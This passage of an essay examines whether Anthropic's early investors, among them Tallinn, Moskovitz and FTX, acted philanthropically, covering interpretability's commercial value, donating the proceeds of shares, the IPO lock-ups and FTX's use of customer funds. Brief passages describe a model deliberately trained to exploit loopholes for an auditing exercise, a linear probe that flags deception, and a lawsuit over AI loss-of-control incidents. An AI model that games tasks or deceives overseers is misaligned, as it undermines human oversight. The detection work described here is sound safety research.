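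The commercial passages are short. He wrote that customers in some industries can't use AI because nobody can explain its decisions, and he gave mortgage assessment as a case where the law requires an explanation. In others, such as high-stakes finance, a few mistakes do too much damage. Later he urged Google DeepMind and OpenAI, which had some interpretability efforts, to spend more on them. He warned that Anthropic would try to use interpretability commercially "to create a unique advantage", especially where customers value explanations, and said that competitors who disliked this should invest more themselves.

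People who hold the commercial view can fairly quote this, since Amodei, who runs the company, says that the research may bring in customers. But a chief executive who cared mainly about the advantage would be unwise to announce it and invite his rivals to catch up. He seems to be using their fear of losing business to get more interpretability research done. That only works if they believe in the advantage, which suggests that he expected a commercial payoff to sound plausible in 2025, but is not evidence that Anthropic began the work four years earlier for that reason. Amodei also gains from looking responsible, so his account of his own motives deserves some skepticism.

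### Checks before release

Using interpretability to check a model before customers get it serves both safety and business. Amodei describes an exercise at Anthropic in which one team deliberately trained a fault into a model, such as a tendency to exploit a loophole in a task, and several other teams had to work out what was wrong. More than one team succeeded, and some of those found interpretability tools useful. In the long run, he hoped to examine every advanced model this way, as a doctor scans a patient, treats the disease and scans again. He expected this to become a key part of how Anthropic tests its most capable models before deploying them.

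The simplest tool of this kind is a linear probe, which Astral Codex Ten explains with a model that has only three neurons. A researcher gives the model many texts about cats, averages each neuron's activation and gets 0.8, 0 and 0.35. To score a new text, she multiplies each neuron's activation by its average and adds the products. A text with activations of 0.7, 0.1 and 0.3 scores about 0.67 and probably has something to do with cats, while one with activations of 0.1, 0.9 and 0 scores 0.08 and probably doesn't.

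If the examples show deception instead of cats, the same sum can be used to warn of deception. It takes almost no computing, so a developer can run it throughout a test or while customers are using the model. Researchers disagree about how far to trust its warnings.

OpenAI is now buying help with similar checks. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, Goodfire's researchers will work inside OpenAI, analysing models during training runs to find faults and improve the models' behaviour. The results are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, though Goodfire will also publish what it discovers. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) called Goodfire's terms the vaguest of the four and questioned what "deep access" to OpenAI's systems would mean. The arrangement may well be a weak test of OpenAI's honesty, but it is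 quite good evidence that a large AI company has a use for interpretability, because a company has little reason to let outsiders debug models during its training runs if it doesn't expect them to find anything.

### Would a company that wanted only profit do this?

A company would have some commercial reasons to fund interpretability research. A model that invents fewer facts is easier to sell, and so is one that can explain why a mortgage was refused. Hyperdimensional's *The Beauty of Something Grown*, an October 2026 essay on Cammarata's claim, argues more broadly that an engineer who understood a model's inner workings could steer it towards better performance and reliability as well as safety. Research that helps find deception might also help find waste, so a company wouldn't have to choose between the two.

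A profit-seeking company would also want to avoid disasters. California sued OpenAI in November 2026 over what the state's attorney general called a loss of control in some 80 incidents, ITPro reports. OpenAI linked its outside assessments to the AI safety accord it had signed at the White House in September. A company in that position buys whatever helps it stay in business. This demand isn't charitable, but it comes from courts and politicians as much as from customers, and hardly any of it existed in 2021.

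Economists have long argued that companies spend too little on basic research because they can't keep the benefits to themselves, which is a reason to doubt that profit alone would be enough to fund interpretability. The problem is severe in this field because Olah's teams have published their methods openly from the beginning, so a rival can use them without paying for them. A purely profit-seeking company in 2021 would also have had to wait years for a tool that customers might want. It would probably have hired a few people to follow the field and waited for someone else to do the expensive part.

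Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so on paper it isn't purely profit-seeking. It can make money for its shareholders but must weigh a stated public purpose alongside their returns. That purpose is to develop advanced AI responsibly for the long-term benefit of humanity. This legal form mainly protects managers who want to spend money on work that may never make a profit. It doesn't oblige Anthropic to spend anything on interpretability.

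Anthropic's voting arrangements could cost its shareholders money, so a sceptic has less reason to dismiss them than the fine words in its charter. Financial Express reports that Anthropic warned buyers in its prospectus that its structure may deprive them of a chance to sell their shares to a bidder at a premium. Founders who wanted only the highest share price would have little reason to accept that, although founders who simply enjoy being in charge might.

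Like Anthropic, Goodfire is a public benefit corporation, and it stated in its first funding announcement that it aimed to "mitigate catastrophic risks". Anthropic's first investment in another start-up was $1 million in Goodfire's Series A. So the two companies that best support the commercial view both profess the motives that the seeding view attributes to donors. There is strong evidence that companies lead interpretability, but much weaker evidence that they do so for profit.

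### Rivals without safety-motivated investors

If Anthropic's motives are mixed, its rivals are a clearer test. A company that spends heavily on interpretability without safety-motivated investors or founders must have its own reasons for doing so.

Few companies have funded interpretability research without any money from safety-motivated donors or investors. OpenAI took $30 million from Open Philanthropy, so its Circuits work isn't a pure case of corporate funding. DeepMind isn't one either, because Tallinn was an early investor before Google bought it in 2014. Google Brain comes closest, since it paid for Olah's early work with no known safety-minded donor involved.

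Spending would be the natural measure of leadership, but none of these companies seems to publish an interpretability budget. Amodei urged Google DeepMind and OpenAI to put more resources into the work, which implies that he thought they were spending too little. His view is weak evidence, though, because he runs a competitor and had just announced that his own company was doing more.

The careers of the leading researchers are more informative. Olah left Google for OpenAI, then left OpenAI for Anthropic. McGrath left the team he had founded at DeepMind because, in Goodfire's words, he believed that "doing his life's work meant going all in on Goodfire". Cammarata was at OpenAI before he joined Goodfire. Companies without a special commitment to interpretability have been willing to start the work, and several of the people who started it then moved to companies that gave it higher priority.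 Some of them may have moved for the shares or the freedom, and four moves by three people is a small sample. Still, the moves are roughly what one would expect if ordinary companies valued the research, but less than its best practitioners did.

OpenAI's behaviour in 2026 fits this view. It had employed two of the field's best-known researchers and let both go. When it badly needed to know why its models had misbehaved, it considered paying over $5 billion for a company where one of those researchers, Cammarata, worked. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman's Eye* reports that Altman was particularly interested in Cammarata's work during the talks.

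### Why dominance today can't settle the question

Someone who believes that philanthropy seeded the team can accept every figure for 2025 and 2026 and reply that the early funding succeeded, because seeding is meant to end with others taking over the cost. If companies had not come to dominate interpretability, people would call the early investments a failure.

Companies' dominance of the field today is weak evidence about whether the team needed its safety-motivated investors. Suppose someone thinks it equally likely that the team would or would not have existed without them. Suppose also that companies had a 90% chance of leading the field by 2026 in either case. Learning that companies do lead it then leaves her at even odds. She should change her mind only if corporate dominance is clearly more likely in one case than the other, and it is hard to see why it would be.

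Goodfire's success doesn't avoid this problem, because Goodfire isn't independent of Anthropic. Menlo Ventures and Eric Schmidt have invested in both companies, Anthropic owns a small stake in Goodfire, and Cammarata learned interpretability alongside Olah. If donors' money did start Anthropic's team, donors may deserve some credit for Goodfire too. They can even claim a little credit for the work at Google DeepMind, since Open Philanthropy once gave Nanda $70,000 for independent research.

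Companies funded this work first, which supports the commercial view better than the fact that they fund it now. Google was paying Olah years before Tallinn bought Anthropic shares, so the investors of 2021 took over funding work that a profitable company had already started. Anyone who argues that those investors seeded the team has to explain why Google, or a company like it, would not have continued the work. Google's record is ambiguous, since it paid for the early research but then let Olah take his plans for a team elsewhere.

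## The view that the philanthropy lies in the proceeds

Tallinn describes his policy as, roughly, "invest in AI and spend the proceeds on AI safety". On this view, buying Anthropic shares in 2021 was an investment like any other, and the philanthropy starts when the investor sells them and gives the money away. Its value depends on how much the shares earn and where the money goes, and hardly at all on whether Google or Tallinn paid for interpretability first.

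He gave this description in the same online discussion where he wrote that Anthropic could easily have raised its money elsewhere. He was replying to people who ask why someone who fears AI would invest in it. He thought Moskovitz had followed much the same policy, and so had the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit Tallinn co-founded that campaigns on the risks of AI.

### His three reasons

Tallinn's first reason is that prominent AI founders have no trouble raising money, so his investment barely speeds up AI. The policy depends on this claim, because a donor who makes a danger worse to pay for protection against it may do more harm than good.

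The second reason is that he gives more when he is richer. The third is that he thinks his giving is needed more if AI progresses quickly, which is also when AI shares do best.

A made-up example shows why that would matter. Suppose a donor has $10 million to invest, and AI is equally likely to move fast or slowly. Ordinary shares would grow to $20 million either way. AI shares would grow to $40 million if AI moved fast and become worthless if it moved slowly, so they would also be worth $20 million on average. Now suppose that a dollar spent on safety does two units of good if AI moves fast and only one if it moves slowly. Ordinary shares would then fund 30 million units of good on average, and AI shares 40 million. She should buy the AI shares because they pay out when her money does the most good.

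The example leaves out other donors. If AI moves fast, everyone else who owns AI shares gets rich too, and some of them will want to fund the same research. Her extra dollar may then do less good than she expected.

Tallinn accepted as fair the criticism that if every safety-minded investor reasons that her own money changes nothing, their combined money and approval might change a lot. Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes about AI risk, turned down a chance to invest in Anthropic because he didn't want to signal approval of its plans and worried that owning shares would bias him in its favour. Tallinn said the signal had made him hesitate too. He discussed it around that time with Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the best-known writers on AI risk, but he still can't see that the world would obviously be better if he had declined to invest.

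The worry about bias is a particular problem for this view, because a donor who plans to give away Anthropic shares has a budget that rises and falls with the share price. She might want strict rules on AI development that would also halve the amount she can give. Tallinn's record on this is fairly good. In 2023, while he owned Anthropic shares, the Future of Life Institute called for a six-month pause in developing the most powerful models.

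### Displacement, and why "Plan A failed"

Tallinn's older reason for investing, which had nothing to do with the proceeds, was to "displace money that doesn't care", as he put it in a 2023 interview for Semafor's *The co-founder of Skype invested in some of AI's hottest startups*. A funding round takes a limited amount of money, so when a safety-motivated investor joins one, the company has one fewer owner who cares only about profit. The investor also gets to talk to the people in charge. By the time of the interview, Tallinn had put more than $100 million into more than 100 start-ups.

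He said much the same in 2024 to Steve Hsu, a physicist who hosts the podcast Manifold, but added that he always tried to be a small investor to avoid speeding the companies up. This is hard to reconcile with his leading Anthropic's first round. Being a small investor also works against the newer policy, since a small holding leaves less to give away.

He tried to get his concerns represented on Anthropic's board by arguing for a seat for Luke Muehlhauser, an AI safety researcher at Open Philanthropy whom he trusted to share them. He didn't want a seat himself because, he later explained, he saw it as a conflict of interest that would interfere with his work with groups like the Future of Life Institute.

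He later told Semafor that the strategy, which he called "Plan A," had failed because people in the companies worried in private but avoided any public step that would deal with the problem. He was disappointed that Anthropic and the other AI companies he had funded hadn't signed the call for a pause. Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, replied that the company has a policy of not signing petitions.

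Tallinn still called Anthropic much more safety-conscious than any other AI company he had seen, and he believed it had delayed its chatbot for safety reasons. But he wasn't sure anyone should be building such systems, and he had worried from the start that one more developer meant proliferation.

His influence has shrunk since then. In April 2026 he told Hsu that each stakeholder had less and less say as Anthropic grew, and that its decisions were hard to follow from outside the San Francisco area. He had no direct part in its decision to hold back Claude Mythos, then its most capable model. He said he doesn't think he can make an AI company do something it doesn't want to do.

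An investor also displaces indifferent money only while he keeps his shares, but he has to sell them before he can give away the proceeds, and the buyer may well not care about safety. This probably matters little at Anthropic now, since its founders control just over half the votes no matter who owns the other shares.

### Why the shares were hard to give away

Anthropic was a private company until November 2026, so shareholders who wanted to sell had to find a private buyer or wait for a tender offer, in which a buyer offers to purchase shares from existing holders at a set price. Sloan reports in *Anthropic founders' combined wealth jumps to $166 bn after record IPO* that Dario and Daniela Amodei took part in two tender offers, in June 2025 and April 2026. It isn't publicly known whether Tallinn has sold any shares.

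Someone in the online discussion asked him whether he had managed to take profits out of Anthropic. He didn't answer directly, but he called illiquidity "a big constraint" on his philanthropy. He also said that investing in start-ups and redistributing the gains doesn't work too well if powerful AI is very close.

That is a serious problem for his third reason. The donor in the example bought AI shares because they would make her rich if AI advanced quickly, but she would then also have less time to sell them. Her $40 million does no good if she can't spend it until the danger has arrived. Tallinn told Hsu in 2026 that he was thinking in terms of years, not decades, so a delay of a year or two could use up much of the time he expects to have.

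His giving grew while the shares were hard to sell. Grants through the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which handles about half of his philanthropy, rose from $16 million in 2022 to $41 million in 2024, by another participant's count. But he said cryptocurrency prices, as well as liquidity, limited those grants, so the increase can't safely be attributed to Anthropic.

### What the listing changed

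Anthropic published its prospectus on 26 October 2026, and its shares began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November, according to SmartAsset. The offer price was $83, and the shares closed the first day at $97.17. The Tech Portal puts the company's value at the offer price at about $1.1 trillion, or $1.5 trillion fully diluted, which includes the shares that would exist if everyone used their stock options and similar rights.

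FTX's old holding gives a rough idea of the return on early shares. It cost $500 million and would have been worth about $37 billion at the offer price, according to Entrepreneur's *Anthropic’s $81 Billion IPO Is the Biggest Ever*. At the same 74-fold return, a donor who had invested $10 million and kept her shares would have had about $740 million. To regret not making a grant in 2021, she would have to believe that a dollar did more than 74 times as much good then as it will when she can spend the proceeds.

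Some people might believe that, since very few researchers worked on interpretability in 2021 and a single grant could have brought in several more. But the figure of 74 also makes the policy look better than it is, because it comes from an investment picked after it had succeeded. Tallinn had to invest in over 100 start-ups, and in 2024 he named only DeepMind and Anthropic as notable AI investments. A donor deciding today should expect something closer to the average return on the whole portfolio.

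The listing also didn't make everyone's shares available immediately. Early shareholders usually sign lock-ups, agreements not to sell for some time after a listing, so that they don't flood the market. At Anthropic, most of them must wait up to 180 days, until about the middle of May 2027. The co-founders and anyone who owns more than 0.5% must wait up to a year. Exceptions cover about 3.6 billion shares. International Business Times' *Anthropic IPO Makes Most of Its Workers Millionaires* reports that ordinary employees could sell up to 10% of their holdings on the first day and can sell up to another 35% after the company reports its 2026 results.

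Tallinn can't sell his shares yet, according to *Dlouhé roky upozorňuje, že AI zničí lidstvo* on the Czech business site CzechCrunch. Whether he can sell in May or must wait until November 2027 may depend on whether he owns more than 0.5% of the company, and the size of his stake isn't public. An American company's prospectus has to name its directors, top executives and anyone with more than 5% of its voting shares, so it can leave out an early investor whose stake has shrunk below that.

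Jaan Tallinn's exact stake is undisclosed, according to Mint's *Who is Jaan Tallinn?*, and he declined to comment, according to the Polish newspaper Rzeczpospolita's *Estoński miliarder przewidział potęgę Anthropic. Teraz może zostać jednym z największych wygranych*. Spark Capital is the only investment firm named in the filing, according to the Japanese edition of Bloomberg's report on the listing's biggest winners, Toyo Keizai's *評価額は約1兆5000億ドル､アンソロピックのIPOで莫大な利益を得る投資家の横顔*. The report's other figures are Bloomberg's estimates or come from unnamed people. Press estimates of Tallinn's stake depend on guesses about how much later rounds diluted it and whether he sold any of it.

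CzechCrunch cites a Forbes figure of about $60 million for Tallinn's total investment in both early rounds. If that is right, he supplied about 30% of the early capital that didn't come from FTX.

### Where the money is now

The table lists the main gifts that people have made or promised from Anthropic shares as of late November 2026, with FTX's holding for comparison. The information on the founders' pledge and the fund comes from the Associated Press report that KSL published. The fund's range runs from 5% of the lower of the two valuations to 5% of the higher.

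| Source of the money | Size | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Tallinn's shares | Not disclosed | He can't sell yet |
| Moskovitz and Tuna's shares | $500 million, as reported in 2025 | A nonprofit owns them |
| The seven co-founders' pledge | $112 billion at the offer price | Promised, and revocable |
| Anthropic Public Benefit Fund | 5% of the company's shares, or $55–75 billion | Planned |
| Employees' gifts, with company matching | No published total | Under way |
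| FTX's shares | About $37 billion, had FTX kept them | Sold in 2024 to repay customers |

Moskovitz and Tuna have gone furthest, transferring Anthropic shares they valued at $500 million to a nonprofit. The earliest report of the transfer seems to be Fortune's of November 2025, which gives its purpose as "to reinvest its returns". According to KSL, a spokesperson later told The New York Times that the couple had made the transfer in 2025 to avoid profiting personally, but didn't name the nonprofit. The shares' current value isn't public, and one can't work it out from the $500 million without knowing when the couple valued them, because Anthropic's valuation tripled between March and September 2025.

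A donor generally can't take back what she has given to a nonprofit, so this is a real gift, unlike a pledge. But the money may stay invested for years before any of it pays for research. It is also a modest part of the couple's giving. They have put another $10 billion into Good Ventures and gave away more than $600 million in 2025. Nearly all of that money presumably came from Facebook.

The founders' pledges are much larger but much weaker. All seven say they will give away 80% of their equity, but Sloan reports that the prospectus describes these pledges as voluntary, revocable and not legally binding. Their size also depends on the share price, and its rise on the first day added about $19 billion. Each founder sold about $280 million of shares in the offering, nearly $2 billion in total, so they have cash to start with. The first gift announced is to Trump Accounts, a US government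 savings programme for children. The Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said that at least one co-founder would soon donate.

Past experience gives some reason for caution about whether the proceeds will be given away. Benjamin Soskis, a historian of philanthropy, told the Associated Press that few technology executives have "actually managed to empty the safe". Hundreds of billionaires have signed the Giving Pledge, a public promise to give away at least half of one's wealth, but Fortune notes that not all have followed through.

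Anthropic's employees may give sooner. When they donate shares, the company adds shares of its own from a separate class, Class N. Many use donor-advised funds, accounts at a charity from which the donor recommends grants later. Adam Nash, who runs a provider of such funds that works with Anthropic, says employees are giving now. But many can't sell or give away most of their shares until spring, and a gift to a donor-advised fund can sit for years without reaching a working charity.

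FTX's investment in Anthropic shows the risk of counting a gift before the donor makes it. Bankman-Fried was one of effective altruism's main backers and would probably have described his policy much as Tallinn does. After FTX collapsed, its bankruptcy estate sold the Anthropic shares for about $1.3 billion. (Fortune's lower figure of $884 million seems to cover only the first batch.) The proceeds rightly went to customers who had lost their deposits. So if the philanthropy lies in the proceeds, FTX's investment, which was 71% of Anthropic's early capital, has not produced any philanthropy and won't.

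### How much of it has reached interpretability

There is no public record that proceeds from any early investor's Anthropic shares have paid for interpretability research. Some undisclosed proceeds may have, since neither employees' donor-advised funds nor the couple's unnamed nonprofit has published a list of grants from these shares.

An indirect effect is more likely. A foundation with plenty of other money can spend more of it now if it expects AI fortunes to arrive later. In July 2026 Coefficient Giving, the grantmaker that Moskovitz and Tuna fund, raised its commitment to GiveWell to $1 billion, partly because it expected much more money for such work in future. Coefficient's chief executive, Alexander Berger, said that the organization might grow a lot and wanted to spend faster. Similar reasoning could explain its recent large grants for AI safety. If this effect is real, Anthropic's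 success is already increasing charitable spending, though the money comes from Facebook and the clearest example is in global health.

The sums still to come could be far larger than everything donors have spent on the field. Tallinn told Hsu in 2026 that the world spends at most $1 billion a year on all AI safety research. The founders' pledge alone would pay for that for more than a century. One percent of the pledge would be $1.1 billion, nearly 300 times the $3.8 million in interpretability grants listed earlier. But the founders haven't promised any of it to interpretability, and charities for the world's poorest people and for animals are hoping for the same money.

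Tallinn may not spend much of his own share of the proceeds on interpretability. When Hsu asked him in 2024 whether the world was investing too little in it, he agreed "on a first level", since companies were spending so much more on making models stronger. But he called safety research a double-edged sword, because a developer who understands a model better can also make it more capable or save computing power. He said he was moving away from safety research, which he had supported for over a decade, and towards what he called direct action, including legislation and mathematical limits on what AI systems can do. By 2026 his main aim was to build public demand for rules on AI.

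### Who gets the credit for the team

If the gift is the proceeds, Anthropic's interpretability team is a by-product of the investment, not a philanthropic achievement. Suppose Tallinn had bought shares in the chipmaker Nvidia in 2021 and planned to give the gains to AI safety groups. People might admire the plan, but nobody would call Nvidia's chips a philanthropic success. Under his policy, the same reasoning applies to Anthropic's research.

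Tallinn could answer that he picked Anthropic over Nvidia partly because of its research, so he should get credit for both the team and the gifts. An investor can have both motives, but credit for the team depends on whether other investors would have supplied the same money. If they would have, his purchase was harmless, but it didn't create the team either. If they wouldn't have, he can claim some credit for the team, but he must also accept some responsibility for adding a competitor to a race he wanted to slow down.

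Even if Tallinn's money only displaced other investors' money and didn't change the amount Anthropic raised, it might have given the company more patient owners, who left its researchers alone. That would be a real contribution to the interpretability team, but it would come from owning the shares, so it falls under the seeding view. Tallinn's account of Plan A gives this possibility little support, because he describes trying to influence the board and the company's public positions and never mentions protecting the interpretability team.

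A donor who finds the policy attractive should therefore judge it as a way of raising money. It has done very well on paper. She doesn't need to care whether Anthropic does good research, but she should care whether its managers are reckless, because the company might then cause the harm she wants to prevent. The interpretability research that her proceeds eventually pay for will most likely happen at a university or a nonprofit, since Anthropic's own team doesn't need her donation. The company held $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September 2026.

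## Was the money philanthropic?

Giving away the gains from an investment is philanthropy, whatever the investment was. Whether Anthropic's early investors were already being philanthropic when they bought their shares depends mostly on what they gave up. An investor who knowingly pays more than her shares are worth gives the company the difference, even if she keeps the shares for life. If she pays the going price, she receives shares of equal value in return, however good her motives.

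### Between a gift and an investment

If the donor with $10 million makes a grant, she gives up all of the money but can specify what it is for.

She could instead make a recoverable grant, which the recipient repays if an agreed event happens, such as the research starting to earn money. She gives up any profit, and she loses the $10 million if that event never happens.

An investor who runs a foundation could make a program-related investment, which may be a loan, a guarantee or a purchase of shares. Under section 4944(c) of the US Internal Revenue Code, the main purpose of the investment must be charitable, and neither income nor a rise in value can be a significant purpose. The investment may still make a profit. Treasury regulations also rule out investments meant to influence legislation or elections.

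Foundations rarely admit to wanting a profit, so a more practical test in the regulations is whether people investing only for profit would probably have accepted the same terms. If so, the investment looks less charitable. A large gain afterwards doesn't by itself prove that the foundation was seeking profit. A foundation that invests in a company this way must also get a written commitment on how the company will use the money. It can count the investment towards the roughly 5% of its assets that it must pay out each year.

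She could also buy shares on worse terms than an ordinary investor would accept. If she pays $10 million for shares that the market would value at $8 million, she gives up $2 million, and the other $8 million is an ordinary investment. She might instead pay the market price but accept fewer rights than other buyers would want.

Finally, she can buy shares on market terms. She takes a risk and ties up her money, but so does everyone who buys shares.

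### Five tests

These arrangements differ in ways that give five tests for any investor who claims to have been philanthropic:

1. Whose money was it? Nobody can be generous with money that belongs to someone else.
2. Did the investor give up the return? A nonprofit may pay full price for shares and still have to use every gain for its mission.
3. Was the price concessionary, meaning that the investor accepted worse terms than a profit-seeking buyer would have?
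4. Did the investor restrict the money to work that benefits the public?
5. What control came with it?

The control test is the hardest to score. Votes and board seats are worth money, so an investor who goes without them gives something up. But a donor may want control to benefit the public, as Open Philanthropy did when it took a seat on OpenAI's board along with its grant.

The table applies the tests to the investors Anthropic named in its two early rounds. "Unclear" means that the evidence discussed below does not settle the point.

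| Investor | Whose money | Return given up | Price concession | Restriction on use | Control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jaan Tallinn | His own | No | Probably none in 2021 | None announced | Sought a board seat for someone he trusted; votes unclear |
| Dustin Moskovitz | His own | Not when he bought | Probably none | None announced | Unclear |
| Center for Emerging Risk Research | A nonprofit's | Private gain ruled out | Probably none in 2021 | None announced | Unclear |
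| Eric Schmidt | Presumably his own | Unclear | Probably none | None announced | Unclear |
| James McClave | Presumably his own | Unclear | Probably none in 2021 | None announced | Unclear |
| Caroline Ellison and Nishad Singh | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | None announced | Unclear |
| FTX | Customers', at least in part | No | Unclear | None announced | None, because the shares had no votes |

Every row has the same entry in the restriction column because Anthropic announced no earmarks in either round. A private agreement could still have restricted how the money was used, and a foundation making a program-related investment would have needed such an agreement in writing.

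### Tallinn and Moskovitz

Tallinn and Moskovitz bought their shares as individuals, so the tax test did not apply to them. It is still a useful standard, and Tallinn's purchase would probably have failed it. He wrote online that the founders could easily have raised the money elsewhere. If so, profit-seeking investors would have accepted much the same terms.

Tallinn went further in the same discussion, writing that the founders could perhaps have got a better valuation. A higher valuation would have given the investors a smaller share for the same money. At the reported valuation of $623 million, $124 million bought about 20% of the company if that figure includes the new money. Had venture firms valued Anthropic at a hypothetical $800 million, the same sum would have bought under 16%. If Tallinn is right, any concession in the Series A went from the founders to the investors, because the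 founders accepted a lower price to get owners they liked.

Tallinn's statement should be treated with some caution, because he was replying to a critic who thought his money had helped to start a dangerous company, and he is less to blame the easier it was for Anthropic to raise money elsewhere.

His motives are harder to judge because he has given two. If he bought the shares to keep out investors who didn't care about safety, the purchase had a public purpose, and a lawyer could at least argue that the profit was incidental. If he bought them to sell at a gain and spend the money on AI safety, the purchase itself was meant only to make money. A foundation could sensibly do the same, but it would be managing its endowment rather than making a program-related investment.

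Both men risked a lot of money on Anthropic in 2021, when it had nothing to sell. That doesn't show they were making a philanthropic sacrifice, because ordinary investors take such risks too. Moskovitz has written about sitting on the board of Vicarious, an AI company that did only research for most of its life and raised many rounds of funding. He recalled that each time it needed someone who got excited about the story, along with some smaller milestones. When Vicarious later earned a little revenue from robotics, investors valued it less.

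Moskovitz has a stronger claim to having given up the return, since he later transferred Anthropic shares to a nonprofit. But he made that decision separately from the investment, after the shares had gone up.

### Did Karnofsky advise Moskovitz to invest?

A critic of Anthropic has written that Holden Karnofsky advised Moskovitz to buy the shares. Karnofsky was then at Open Philanthropy, which Moskovitz funds, and his wife, Daniela Amodei, was Anthropic's president. If the claim is true, Karnofsky, whom Moskovitz relied on for advice about giving, recommended a company in which his own family had a large interest.

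The claim, which the critic makes in one sentence of a footnote, is plausible but unconfirmed. In comments on the EA Forum, a discussion site for effective altruists, Moskovitz has credited Karnofsky with much of the direction of his giving, and singled out AI as an area other advisers probably wouldn't have raised. It's easy to believe the two men talked about Anthropic, but Moskovitz was writing about grants and didn't mention the investment.

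Karnofsky has publicly disclosed his conflict of interest. METR, an organisation that tests what AI models can do, states on its author page *Holden Karnofsky* that he is married to Anthropic's president and has a financial interest in both Anthropic and OpenAI through her. On the EA Forum, Karnofsky wrote that he had expected readers to assume his wife owned significant equity in Anthropic, and that he had edited a post to make this explicit. He declined to give the amount. He also apologised for seeming to dismiss the conflict, and said he hadn't meant to claim that it had no effect on his views.

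These disclosures were for people reading his work, so they don't show what he told Moskovitz in 2021. But Moskovitz almost certainly knew about the connection. In the same comment about his giving, he thanked Daniela Amodei for luring Karnofsky to San Francisco for their first meeting, about 14 years earlier.

The conflict of interest matters less for a purchase than it would for a grant. If Karnofsky had recommended that a charitable foundation give money to his wife's company, the public would have had good reason to object, because a foundation's money is meant for public purposes. Moskovitz was spending his own money and got shares for it, so he was the one who stood to lose if the advice was bad.

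If true, the claim would be some evidence that Moskovitz saw the purchase as an extension of his giving, since he took the advice of Karnofsky, who guided that giving. It would also make the purchase weaker evidence that an impartial expert on charity had judged Anthropic a good cause. *Anthropic hired president Daniela Amodei’s husband* (Mathews and Goldman, 2025) reports that Karnofsky joined the company's technical staff in January 2025 to work on its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic's rules for managing the risks of powerful models.

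### A nonprofit and two private investors

The Center for Emerging Risk Research has the best claim to being a philanthropic investor. As a nonprofit, it had no owners who could keep the gains. Tallinn could change his mind and spend his Anthropic money on himself, which the Center's managers could not properly do with the Center's money.

Being a nonprofit doesn't make the Center's purchase charitable. Universities and hospitals are nonprofits too, and they buy shares in all sorts of companies to grow their endowments. If the Center bought Anthropic shares because it expected the company to make AI safer, the purchase resembles a program-related investment. If it wanted a good return to spend on other work, the purchase resembles an ordinary endowment investment. The Center's name and its giving to the Cooperative AI Foundation make a safety motive likely, but they are consistent with either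 reason for buying.

It is also uncertain how much this matters in dollars, since the Center's part of each round isn't public.

It is safer to leave Schmidt and McClave out of the safety-motivated total until there is a statement from either man about why he invested. Both invested alongside Tallinn, but people join a funding round for different reasons. Schmidt later bought shares in Goodfire, so he has twice backed companies known for interpretability. Menlo Ventures, an ordinary venture firm, has done the same. McClave invested in both of Anthropic's early rounds, which suggests that he liked what he saw, but the appeal could have been the safety research or the prospects for profit.

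### What FTX bought

FTX's case differs in almost every respect, and its investment made up 71% of the early capital. FTX bought the shares through a subsidiary called Clifton Bay, according to the cryptocurrency news site Unchained. Axios' *FTX may be able to repay all customers and creditors* (2024) puts Anthropic's valuation at the time at $3.4 billion. That was more than five times the Series A valuation, and Anthropic still had no product.

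FTX's $500 million would have bought almost 15% of Anthropic if the $3.4 billion valuation included the new money, or a little under 13% if it didn't. By February 2024, later investors had diluted the stake to about 7.8%, according to the American Bankruptcy Institute's summary of a Wall Street Journal report.

Tallinn has pointed out that FTX's shares carried no votes. Most venture investors with such a large stake would have asked for some say, so Bankman-Fried gave something up. One can't tell how much that was worth without knowing what the shares would have cost with votes. The lack of votes mattered to Anthropic when FTX collapsed in November 2022. People who followed the laboratory wondered whether the bankrupt exchange, or whoever bought its assets, might end up controlling it, but nobody could gain control through shares that carried no votes.

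It is unclear whether FTX overpaid. The other Series B buyers either belonged to Bankman-Fried's circle or already owned Anthropic shares, so no outside investor confirmed the price by paying it. The shares' later rise doesn't show that the price was fair, because a buyer can overpay and then get lucky.

### Whose money it was

Prosecutors at Bankman-Fried's trial in October 2023 set out to show that FTX's customers had paid for his investments. Their main witness on this was Peter Easton, an accounting professor at the University of Notre Dame, who worked with a team from the consulting firm Brattle Group. According to the website of the university's Mendoza College of Business, he studied bank statements, wire transfers and other documents from Alameda, Bankman-Fried's trading firm.

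When a firm mixes its own money with its customers', it is hard to trace whose money was spent, but an accountant can still work out the minimum that came from customers. Suppose an account holds $100, of which $80 belongs to customers, and the firm spends $50. At most $20 of that was the firm's own, so at least $30 came from customers. If the firm had no money of its own in the account, all $50 came from customers.

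Easton found that FTX had owed its customers more than it held since at least 2021. At the worst point, it held $2 billion against more than $11 billion in customer deposits. DL News reported that when prosecutors asked him in court about several investments, including Anthropic, he said the money "must have come from customer funds".

Unchained reported Easton's testimony that customers' money paid for all of the investment in the trading firm Modulo Capital and part or all of several others, including Anthropic. The trial evidence therefore strongly supports the claim that customers' money paid for at least some of the Anthropic shares, but press accounts differ on whether it paid for all of them.

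Some customers were sure that their deposits had paid for FTX's Anthropic shares. In February 2024 FTX's bankruptcy estate, which was gathering the exchange's assets to repay people, asked the court for permission to sell the shares. Kavuri, Abd-El-Razek and Rabitte (2024), in *Limited Objection*, opposed the sale with a company called Noia Capital. They argued that the estate didn't own the shares and so couldn't sell them. Under FTX's terms of service, they said, customers still owned what they deposited, so they should also own whatever FTX bought with those deposits.

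Their filing mentions a constructive trust, a remedy in which a court treats property bought with another person's money as held for that person. They cited Easton's testimony as tracing the full $500 million from customers' deposits to Anthropic, and they wrote that Bankman-Fried had admitted as much on the stand. They had money at stake in the dispute, so their summary of his testimony isn't neutral. Their best evidence was an earlier statement by the estate, their opponent, that FTX's business ventures were "all paid for using comingled and misappropriated funds".

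The American Bankruptcy Institute reports that Judge John Dorsey approved the sale after the estate reached a compromise with the objectors, so the legal argument about who owned the shares seems to have ended in a deal. The accounting evidence is about as good as one could expect. Even if some of the dollars came from elsewhere, FTX already owed its customers more than it had, so anything it spent made it less able to pay them back.

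### The sales of 2024

The estate sold the shares in two batches. The table combines data from The Block's *FTX to sell two-thirds of Anthropic stake for $884 million* and crypto.news' *FTX sells remaining Anthropic shares for $452m*.

| Sale | Shares | Price per share | Proceeds | Largest buyer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2024 | 29.5 million | $30 | $884 million | ATIC Third International Investment, $500 million |
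| A little over two months later | 15 million | $30 | $452 million | G Squared, $135 million |
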